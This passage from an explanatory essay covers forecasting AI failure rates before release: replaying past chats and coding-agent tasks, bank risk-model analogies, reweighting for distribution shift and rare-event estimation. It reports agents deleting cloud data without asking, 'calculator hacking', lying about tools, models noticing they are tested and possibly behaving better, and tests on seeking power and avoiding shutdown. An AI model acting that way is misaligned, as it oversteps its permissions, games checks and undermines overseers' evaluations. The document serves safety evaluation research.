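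Some of the error was consistent enough to correct. The harassment forecasts were too low for all three releases, by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7. Multiplying GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 by the average of the two earlier factors would have given about 68, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. Forecasts of calculator hacking would be harder to correct this way, because the behaviour is recent and depends on a tool.

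A developer can check the environment before release by having the old model replay its own conversations. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. GPT-5.5's simulated rates differed from its real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Some of the differences in misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

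The changed conversations mattered less, but the study covers only a few months of one product. Williams and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how well old conversations would predict the behaviour of a model with markedly new abilities.

### The forecasts that OpenAI could not score

OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts but has not been able to check them all. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), released with the model in April, predicted rates of forbidden content and warned that the method was experimental and sometimes had "significant biases". By the time the GPT-5.6 card came out, OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to compare those predictions fairly with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour. OpenAI said it would prioritise such checks in future.

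In April OpenAI forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. It forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the next series. But when it simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant change in harassment, so most of the drop must come from the change in method.

A bank that replaces its VaR model can still compare yesterday's forecast with today's loss, because it calculates the loss from its accounts, without the model. In a deployment simulation, the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so a developer who improves the grader has to keep the old version running until it has graded the outcomes needed to check the old forecasts.

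### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying an AI agent's tasks is riskier than replaying a chat, because an agent also runs programs, edits files and changes data. An unreleased agent tested on live systems may cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Rebuilding every system as it was at the time is often impractical, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses.

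They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The model imitating the tools could use four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that a repeated command gets the same answer, including any error message
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of commands and responses from other tasks
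- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the team showed a judge built on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the team had spent eight rounds tuning the simulator and the judge against each other, and later simulations did slightly worse. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol's own work and 42.6% of the time for that of GPT-6 Astra, a later model. Perhaps this was because the newer judge was better at spotting differences.

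A simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rates, so the rates need a separate check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. This is the best sign so far that the method can give a correct warning about agents, although it covers only use inside one company.

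OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger difference in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each replayed the same 54,218 coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

### Whether the model notices the test

Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Its written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI notes that several models produced the original work, so the last figure isn't directly comparable. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is only partly reassuring, because the filter misses any suspicion a model doesn't write down.

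The earlier results were better for ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For traditional tests, which ranged from competition mathematics to scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, it classified between 98.9% and 100% as tests.

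GPT-5.2 flagged 5.1% of the simulated conversations, but it flagged real ones just as often, so its answers gave no useful indication of which were simulated. Many of the real conversations it flagged came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It recognised traditional tests largely by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

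The team also counted how often GPT-5.2 mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test of its alignment. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks and 26.8% of tests for scheming. Oddly, the rate was lower in simulated conversations than in real ones. A commenter on a forum post about the study, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggested that models suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. If that explains the gap, the chat simulation may have had unrealistically few of these problems.

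In all these chat comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable model might notice the difference in style.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection. The users got free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each replay 100,000 of these conversations.

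Forecasts made from WildChat had an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those made from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were still right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. This is unsurprising, since most WildChat conversations are short and use no tools. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the test at a rate similar to its real one.

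Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to recognise deception. Withholding it raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. This may mean that everyday chats reveal something about more dangerous behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday failures. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with another OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the order, but this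 doesn't rule out that bias.

All these results come from OpenAI, which trained the models, wrote the graders' instructions and holds the private conversations. An outsider can repeat the WildChat replay but can't check its forecasts against real ChatGPT use. Williams and colleagues encourage other AI companies to compare public conversations with their private ones.

### Replaying the refund agent's conversations

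Suppose the retailer's agent has been running for some months when the developer offers a new model. The retailer can sample customers' messages from the past month and have the new model answer them. Its forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, but the replay measures failures per reply, so the retailer first has to convert the forecast. If the agent replies five times in an average conversation, and a failed conversation usually contains one bad reply, the forecast becomes 2 failures per 100,000 replies. A replay of 200,000 replies would then produce about four failures, which is too few for a reliable test. The retailer would have to replay a million replies to expect 20 failures.

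To replay conversations without issuing real refunds, the retailer needs a copy of its order database and a refund tool that only records requests. The new model and the grader should also both see the date of the original conversation. If the model saw today's date, a customer who asked for a refund on day 28 of a 30-day return period would appear to be weeks late, and the model would refuse a refund that the policy allowed. If the grader saw today's date, it would count a correct refund as a failure.

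Before trusting the result, the retailer should have the old model replay the same messages. Suppose the old model fails in 4 of every 100,000 real replies but only 2 of every 100,000 replayed ones. The simulation is missing half of the old model's failures, so if the new model also fails twice per 100,000 in replay, its real rate may well be 4. One possible cause is the order lookup. If the real lookup sometimes times out and the agent then promises a refund without checking, a simulated lookup that never times out will hide those failures.

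## Correcting a forecast when use changes

Replaying last month's conversations shows how a new model would have treated last month's customers. If next month's customers ask for different things, the forecast can be wrong even when the replay was accurate. The retailer can correct for some of these changes with simple arithmetic, but for others it has no data on which to base a correction.

### Five kinds of change

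The retailer can usually tell the causes of distribution shift apart by looking at how its monitoring data changed:

| What changes | What the retailer sees |
|---|---|
| Different users or tasks | The mix of request types, languages or products moves, but the failure rate within each type stays level |
| Users adapt to the agent | Returning customers gradually write differently, and failure rates within types drift |
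| New tools or permissions | Calls to a tool with no earlier record appear on a known date |
| Attackers adapt | Failures jump in one request type and share similar wording, accounts or cards |
| Silent updates to the model or its instructions | Replies change overnight across many request types, while customers' messages look the same |

A silent update is the easiest to confirm. The retailer can run the same few hundred test conversations through the agent every night. The customers' messages in them never change, so a lasting change in the replies must come from the agent or its tools. A few hundred conversations are too few to measure a rate of 10 failures per 100,000, but they can show that the agent has started handing twice as many customers to staff.

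The causes of a change in failure rates are harder to separate when several things change together. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in failure rates within a single ChatGPT deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI had also updated the models' standing instructions during those deployments, so users may have caused only part of the variation. This variation is a reason to replay the most recent conversations available, but a longer period captures seasonal differences better. A retailer preparing for January would learn more about refund requests from last January's conversations than from November's.

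### An experiment on changing prompts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested how much such changes affect a model's replies. They used English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They trained small open models on prompts and replies from one period, group of users or place, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's replies with those of a model built from the same base but trained on data that matched the test prompts, and judged which reply was better. The experiment covered 81 trained models and 192 combinations of training and test data.

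| Training and test prompts differ in | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The similarity score, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96. The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

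Models trained on older prompts did worse as the gap in time grew. The overall effect of time looks mild partly because the competing model's training data also included the earlier months. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different months, yet models mismatched by user group lost twice as often as those mismatched by month. An automatic alarm based on similarity scores can therefore detect that prompts have changed, but it's a poor guide to how much worse a model will do.

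Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of shift. Later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit formatting instructions, which is consistent with users learning what the system can do. Heavy users often reused templates. The experiment measured the quality of single replies from small models, so it doesn't estimate how much a misbehaviour rate would change.

### Reweighting the old conversations

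When only the mix of requests changes, the retailer can correct its forecast by importance weighting, which counts each old conversation more heavily if its type has become more common and less heavily if it has become rarer. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes many uses of the method, including correction for distribution shift.

Suppose the retailer has graded a million past conversations, about five months' worth. It sorts them into requests for information and requests for refunds, and finds that refund requests were 5% of the total but produced 43 of the 100 failures. It expects refund requests to reach 40% in January, when people return Christmas presents. The weight for each type is its new share divided by its old share:

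| | Information requests | Refund requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old conversations | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| Failures per 100,000 | 6 | 86 | 10 |
| New share ÷ old share | 60% ÷ 95% | 40% ÷ 5% | |
| Weight | 0.63 | 8 | |
| Weighted failures | 36 | 344 | 380 |

The weighted estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed conversations divided by the number of old conversations. Here it is 380 divided by a million, or 38 per 100,000. The agent's failure rate has almost quadrupled, even though the agent has not become worse at either kind of request.

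With only two types of conversation, the retailer could get the same answer by adding 60% of one failure rate (6) to 40% of the other (86). Weights are more convenient when the retailer also sorts conversations by language, product and time of day.

By the same arithmetic, a rise in refund requests from 5% to about 14% would by itself explain the failed backtest, in which the retailer forecast 10 failures per 100,000 and observed 17.5. The retailer can check this by counting that month's refund requests. If they were still 5% of the total, the agent must have been failing more often on at least one type of request.

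The forecast of 10 was still wrong, and reweighting it after the count could become another way to make a bad forecast look good. To prevent this, the retailer can record the separate rates of 6 and 86 before launch, along with the total. It can then score both the original total and the total those rates imply for the mix of requests that arrived.

### What the weights assume

Importance weighting assumes that the failure rate within each type stays the same. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly in its method for predicting a model's score in use from its results on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The assumption could easily fail in January, when many people returning presents have no receipt and the agent may handle them worse than it handled the customers who asked for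 refunds in October.

The retailer could treat refund requests without a receipt as a separate type, but using more types leaves fewer failures in each. With ten types, 43 failures average about four per type. Zhang and colleagues reduce the need for human labels by combining a small labelled sample with easily obtained signals, such as another model's scores, for every item. This made their estimates 2.7 to 11 times as efficient across eight benchmarks. Those experiments measured accuracy on each type of question. The paper gives only theory for scores reweighted to match real use, and failures as rare as the retailer's may be harder to estimate.

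A changed mix can also make the correction for grader errors wrong, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. The earlier grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.05% of good conversations. When the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000, about 15% of its flags are real failures. When the rate is 38 per 100,000, about 41% are. A retailer that checked the flags in October and assumed in January that 15% were still real would estimate the January rate at about 14 per 100,000 instead of 38. The catch rate and false-alarm rate are safer to reuse, provided January's conversations are no harder to grade.

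### How much data is left after weighting

Large weights make an estimate depend on a small part of the data. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of conversations. If it is half that number, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from half as many unweighted conversations, according to *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020). For the retailer's January forecast, the million old conversations have an effective sample size of about 279,000.

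Even that number overstates the precision of the January estimate. The formula uses only the weights, but most of the weighted failures come from refund requests, each of which counts eight times. The estimate is about as precise as one from 137,000 fresh conversations with the new mix. If failures are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 28 to 48 per 100,000.

The loss is much worse when an evaluator corrects for a new model by reweighting an old model's work. Each recorded task is weighted by how much more or less likely the new model would have been to take the same steps, and this weight is the product of the weights for each step. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that the average squared weight can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps.

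Suppose the average squared weight for a single step is 1.2. The effective sample size for one-step tasks is then 83% of the number recorded. If the steps are independent, a million recorded tasks have an effective size of about 26,000 when each task has 20 steps and about 110 when each has 50.

*OTROPE* (2026) finds that a standard correction of this kind fails on text from language models. Its alternative gives more weight to old replies that are closer in meaning to the new ones, without calculating how likely each model was to write a given reply. This performed better than existing methods in the paper's tests of single replies. For the retailer, it is simpler to replay the conversations through the new model and use weights only for changes in what customers ask.

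### A tool with no history

Now suppose the retailer gives the agent a fifth tool, which can send a refund to a different card when a customer's old card has expired. The retailer expects the agent to use it in 2% of conversations. In the old data the share was zero, so the weight would be 2% divided by zero, which is undefined.

Importance weighting requires that every situation expected in the new data also occurred in the old data. This is called the overlap condition, and *Probability measure changes in Monte Carlo simulation* (2018) states that the method cannot be used without it. Collecting more old conversations would not help, because none of them could include the missing tool.

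Without further assumptions, the retailer can only calculate a range. If the other 98% of conversations still fail at 10 per 100,000, they contribute 9.8 failures to every 100,000 conversations. The 2% that use the new tool could contribute between zero (if none fail) and 2,000 (if all do). The total is therefore between about 10 and 2,010 per 100,000, a range too wide to be useful.

Chen and colleagues explain that the width of such a range depends on what the evaluator assumes. If the retailer assumes that conversations with the new tool fail at most ten times as often as ordinary refund requests, the upper limit falls to about 27. But nothing in the old data supports the factor of ten, so a small supervised pilot would be better. If 3,000 pilot conversations that use the tool produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 100 failures per 100,000 such conversations. Conversations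 with the tool would then add at most 2 to the total, provided the pilot customers resemble later ones.

Replaying old conversations with the new tool switched on may reveal some cases where the agent uses it when it shouldn't. But the replay can't show how the agent handles customers who ask for the tool, because no customers asked for it in those conversations.

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank must cover any risk without enough price data with a stress scenario at least as cautious as its treatment of other risks. If the supervisor finds the scenario unacceptable, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. The retailer can also calculate a maximum loss if it limits what the tool can pay. With 4,000 uses a month and a cap of $50 per use, the tool's losses can't exceed $200,000 a month, even if every use fails.

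### Calibrating to a bad year

Banks also prepare for changed conditions by calculating their risk as if a past crisis were happening again. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011) introduced this after most banks' trading losses in the financial crisis had far exceeded the capital the rules required. Banks had to calculate a "stressed" VaR from a one-year period of large losses, in addition to the usual VaR from the most recent year.

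The current rules replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of occasions, when setting capital. The bank must search back to at least 2007 for the 12 months that would have been worst for the portfolio it holds now. Some of today's risks have no price history that long, so the bank uses a smaller set of risks that do and scales up the result:

stressed loss = loss in the bad year, smaller set × (loss in the current year, full set ÷ loss in the current year, smaller set)

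Suppose a smaller set of risk factors gives a loss of $80 million in the stress period and $40 million in current conditions, while the full set gives $50 million in current conditions. The stressed loss for the full set is then estimated as $80 million × 50/40, or $100 million. The smaller set must give at least 75% of the full set's figure in current conditions, and the ratio of the full set's figure to the smaller set's can't go below 1.

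The retailer could likewise publish two forecasts, 10 per 100,000 for the recent mix of requests and 38 for the worst mix in its records. Like a bank, it should choose the month whose mix would be worst for its current agent. This may not be the month when the most failures occurred, because an earlier agent may have had different weaknesses.

A stressed forecast is more robust than a guess at next month's mix because the retailer doesn't have to predict when the bad month will come. But it relies on the worst month on record, which includes only what customers had already thought of doing with the tools that existed then.

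### When people react to the forecast

Both methods treat risk like the weather, which a forecast doesn't change. The economist Jón Daníelsson (2001) argued in *The Emperor has no Clothes* that this is a basic mistake in bank risk models. When banks act on a risk forecast, their trades move prices. This hardly matters in normal times, when some banks sell while others buy. In a crisis, banks with similar models and limits try to sell the same assets at the same time.

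Daníelsson's main example is the Russian crisis of 1998. Price swings in some assets more than doubled, which pushed many banks over their risk limits, and the resulting sales made prices fall further. He concluded that a risk model "breaks down when used for regulatory purposes". The same thing can happen without regulation. In the 1987 crash, many investors tried to make the same trades because they were all using portfolio insurance, a strategy of trading futures to limit losses.

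His conclusion is too sweeping for everyday risks, as his own later work suggests. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) say that treating risk as independent of people's reactions is usually harmless when events are frequent and participants have little strategic effect on one another, but seriously misleading for financial crises. Most of the retailer's customers want to find a parcel and won't change their behaviour because of its risk controls, whereas professional fraudsters will.

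If many shops rent the same language model, they may recreate the banks' problem, because a wording that works on one agent may work on the others, and their separate forecasts could all fail in the same week. The nearest estimate comes from finance. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investors whose AI systems receive similar signals and learn from prices that their own trades have moved. Their model, with parameters estimated partly from US investment managers' filings, implies that extreme losses are 18% to 54% larger, but this range is not a measurement of actual crisis losses.

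Machine-learning researchers study such feedback as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that forecasts a clear road, which then fills with drivers who saw the forecast. Machine-learning theory usually assumes that data come from a fixed source. Performative prediction replaces that source with a "distribution map", which specifies the data that would result from using each possible model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which people react to a model and developers retrain it on data affected by that reaction.

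A forecast can come true despite the feedback. Suppose the retailer assigns more staff to check refunds when it forecasts more failures, and the actual number of failures per 100,000 is 20 minus half the forecast. A forecast of 10 then leads to 15 failures, and a new forecast of 15 leads to 12.5. Further updates converge on about 13.3, the only forecast that comes true. Economists proved in 1954 that at least one such forecast exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and stays within fixed limits.

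Repeated updating doesn't always find it. If staff react more strongly, so that the actual rate is 30 minus one and a half times the forecast, only a forecast of 12 comes true. But updating from 10 gives 15, then 7.5, then 18.75, each further away than the last. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a similar condition for retraining a model. Retraining is guaranteed to settle if

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε is how strongly the data react to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the model's error grows as its settings move away from the best ones, and β is how much a change in the data alters the direction of the next adjustment. A model that has settled is the best one for the data it helped to create, but another model might do better on the data that it would create.

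For example, an agent that is rude to customers who want refunds may drive them to the telephone. If refund requests fall from 5% to 1% of chats, the overall failure rate drops from 10 to 6.8 per 100,000, even though the agent handles neither refund requests nor other chats any better. The retailer would notice this only if it tracked the two types of chat separately and monitored its telephone calls.

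The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats attacks on a model as a form of performative prediction, but fraudsters keep learning while the agent stays the same. The retailer can't expect the failure rate for fraudsters to settle, so it needs to repeat the backtest even when it has changed nothing.

Accuracy may not be the right goal when a forecast affects the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find predictions that shape events and still match them statistically, but warns that such predictions are not always desirable. In the first staffing example, the accurate forecast is 13.3 failures per 100,000 conversations. A forecast of 20 would lead to more checking and only 10 failures. After 200,000 conversations, Kupiec's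 test would reject the forecast of 20, even though it would lead to fewer forbidden refunds than the accurate one.

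## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of 1 million. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per million, 30 times the true rate. A chatbot with a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

Suppose that in rare cases, when a customer asks for a refund on one order, the retailer's agent refunds everything that customer has ever bought. At 200,000 conversations a month, a rate of one in 10 million means one case about every four years. The retailer couldn't backtest a forecast of that rate either, because it would need 200 million conversations, or 83 years, to expect 20 failures. It has to estimate the rate from less extreme, more common events, as banks do for their largest losses.

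### How banks extrapolate to extreme losses

A bank with four years of records has about 1,000 daily results, but it may want to know what it could lose on the worst day in 10,000. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such questions. One of its main results is that, for a wide range of distributions, losses beyond a high threshold approximately follow a single formula. The bank can therefore set aside its ordinary days and fit the formula to its worst ones:

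share of days with a loss above u + y = (share of days above u) × (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the threshold, y is the amount by which a loss exceeds it, σ sets the typical size of that excess and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−y/σ), so larger losses become exponentially rarer. A negative ξ means losses have an upper limit, and a positive ξ means very large losses are much more common than when ξ is zero.

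Suppose the bank loses more than $5 million on 5% of days, and σ is $2 million:

| Shape of the tail | Loss exceeded on 1 day in 100 | Loss exceeded on 1 day in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ξ = −0.3 | $7.6 million | $10.6 million |
| ξ = 0 | $8.2 million | $17.4 million |
| ξ = 0.3 | $9.1 million | $41.3 million |

The three tails are hard to tell apart where the bank has data, but for the rarest days the highest estimate is almost four times the lowest. The bank has to estimate ξ from only about 50 days above the threshold.

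### Why bank rules moved to expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond the VaR threshold, so it reflects the size of the large losses that VaR leaves out. Suppose two banks each have 25 losses above their 97.5% VaR in 1,000 days. The first bank's losses average $6 million. The second has 24 losses averaging $6 million and one of $100 million. Both banks can have the same VaR, but the average loss beyond it is $6 million for the first and $9.8 million for the second.

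The Basel Committee (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall because it captures such tail risk better. According to Mondaq's *Basel Committee issues consultative document on review of trading book capital requirements*, the Committee thought banks used VaR largely because of precedent and industry practice. The Basel Committee (2016) made the change in its new standards, aiming to keep banks adequately capitalised during severe market stress.

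If losses follow a normal distribution, expected shortfall at 97.5%, the level banks use, is almost the same as VaR at 99% (2.34 standard deviations compared with 2.33). The switch from VaR to expected shortfall therefore mainly affects portfolios with heavier tails.

Expected shortfall is harder to backtest than VaR because few days provide evidence about it. A year has only about six trading days with losses beyond the 97.5% threshold, and if one of those losses is ten times as large as each of the others, the average is 2.5 times what it would otherwise be. Expected shortfall forecasts are also harder to score. Some scoring rules give the true VaR the best average score in the long run. Statisticians have proved that no such rule exists for expected shortfall alone, although one exists for the two measures together.

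Risk.net's *In-depth introduction* says some people found it odd that regulators proposed to stop using VaR to set capital but wanted to keep counting VaR exceptions. The compromise seems reasonable, since a count of exceptions can at least show whether the model puts the start of the tail in the right place. The retailer would have even less data on the size of its worst losses. If it confirmed 35 wrong refunds in a month, the worst 2.5% of them would be less than one refund.

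### Forecasting the riskiest query from a small test

A bank can extrapolate from moderately bad days, but an AI test that records only "failed" or "did not fail" may have no failures to extrapolate from. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal a thousand times may get a harmful answer the next time.

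These probabilities can range from almost one to less than one in a trillion. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, which is higher for riskier queries:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

This applies the ξ = 0 case of extreme value theory to the scores. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for s and convert that score back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−s)).

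On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the developer of the retailer's model tests 1,000 customer queries for the whole-history refund, and the factor is 0.75:

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest query | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | from the test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | from the test |
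| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

The same line also gives forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one failure if each of n queries gets one reply. That chance can be high even when no single query is very risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on harmful instructions for 19 chemical and biological topics, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. They also asked a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, while varying the system prompt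 (the assistant's standing instructions).

They compared the line with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

| Average error of the forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
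| Share of queries above a chosen probability, harmful instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, harmful instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line was clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports a more favourable result: 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Across all the test sizes, 72% were. For the average error to reach 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong, typically by a factor of more than 1,000. But most of these errors involved very small probabilities, and the average difference between forecast and actual probability was below 0.02.

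The method did better in a smaller but more realistic experiment. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each query and checked them for a keyword from the harmful instructions, instead of calculating the probability of one fixed sentence. The forecast for the riskiest query was off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. When no test query had reached a 50% chance of producing the keyword but a later one did, the forecast correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

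None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would require a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales but haven't shown that it does.

### Sampling replies that a model rarely writes

For most of their results, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. A model can phrase the same harmful advice in many other ways, and ordinary sampling is a slow way to measure their combined probability. If a query gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have a 95% chance of producing none.

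Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model instead. They create it by activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes, in this case to make refusals less likely. A grader marks the harmful replies, and each one then counts according to how likely the original model was to write it:

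probability of harm = average of (1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe one)

Suppose 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as 0.0002. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the probability that the original model writes a harmful reply.

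This is also importance weighting, applied to replies instead of past conversations, and very uneven weights would again make the estimate unreliable. The researchers therefore keep the unsafe version close to the original, either by blending the two models' word choices or by switching to the original after the first few words.

They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. The estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar accuracy, not counting the samples used to tune the unsafe version. The reference figures came from 10,000 ordinary replies per request, so they can't confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, and some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a retailer that rents a model usually doesn't have.

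In the experiments, testing a single reply per query missed many possible failures. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when each was sampled 10,000 times. Harmless-looking changes of wording could also make failure much more likely. One request had a failure probability of about 1 in 8 million with Llama, but the worst of 25 rewordings had a probability of 28%.

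Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. If F is the share of test queries with a failure probability no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is

1 − F^n

The predictions followed the actual results closely on a graph, but the paper gives no numerical error. The test was also fairly easy because the researchers split the rewordings at random, and with 25 rewordings of each request, almost every request had some in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests. Keeping all the rewordings of a request in the same group would have been a better test of new requests. Because F comes directly from the test queries, this formula can't predict a probability higher than the highest one in the test.

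Steering the model makes rare replies easier to sample, but an evaluator may also need to find rare queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this in stages. An evaluator could, for instance, keep the tenth of prompts that produce the longest replies, generate variations of them, and again keep the top tenth. Four such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of excessively long replies from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts were artificial strings of word fragments, and the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

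Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in small models. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. The ranking of the two leading alternatives depended on how heavily the scoring rule penalised underestimates, so an evaluator should choose that penalty before comparing methods.

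### When the tail is not a straight line

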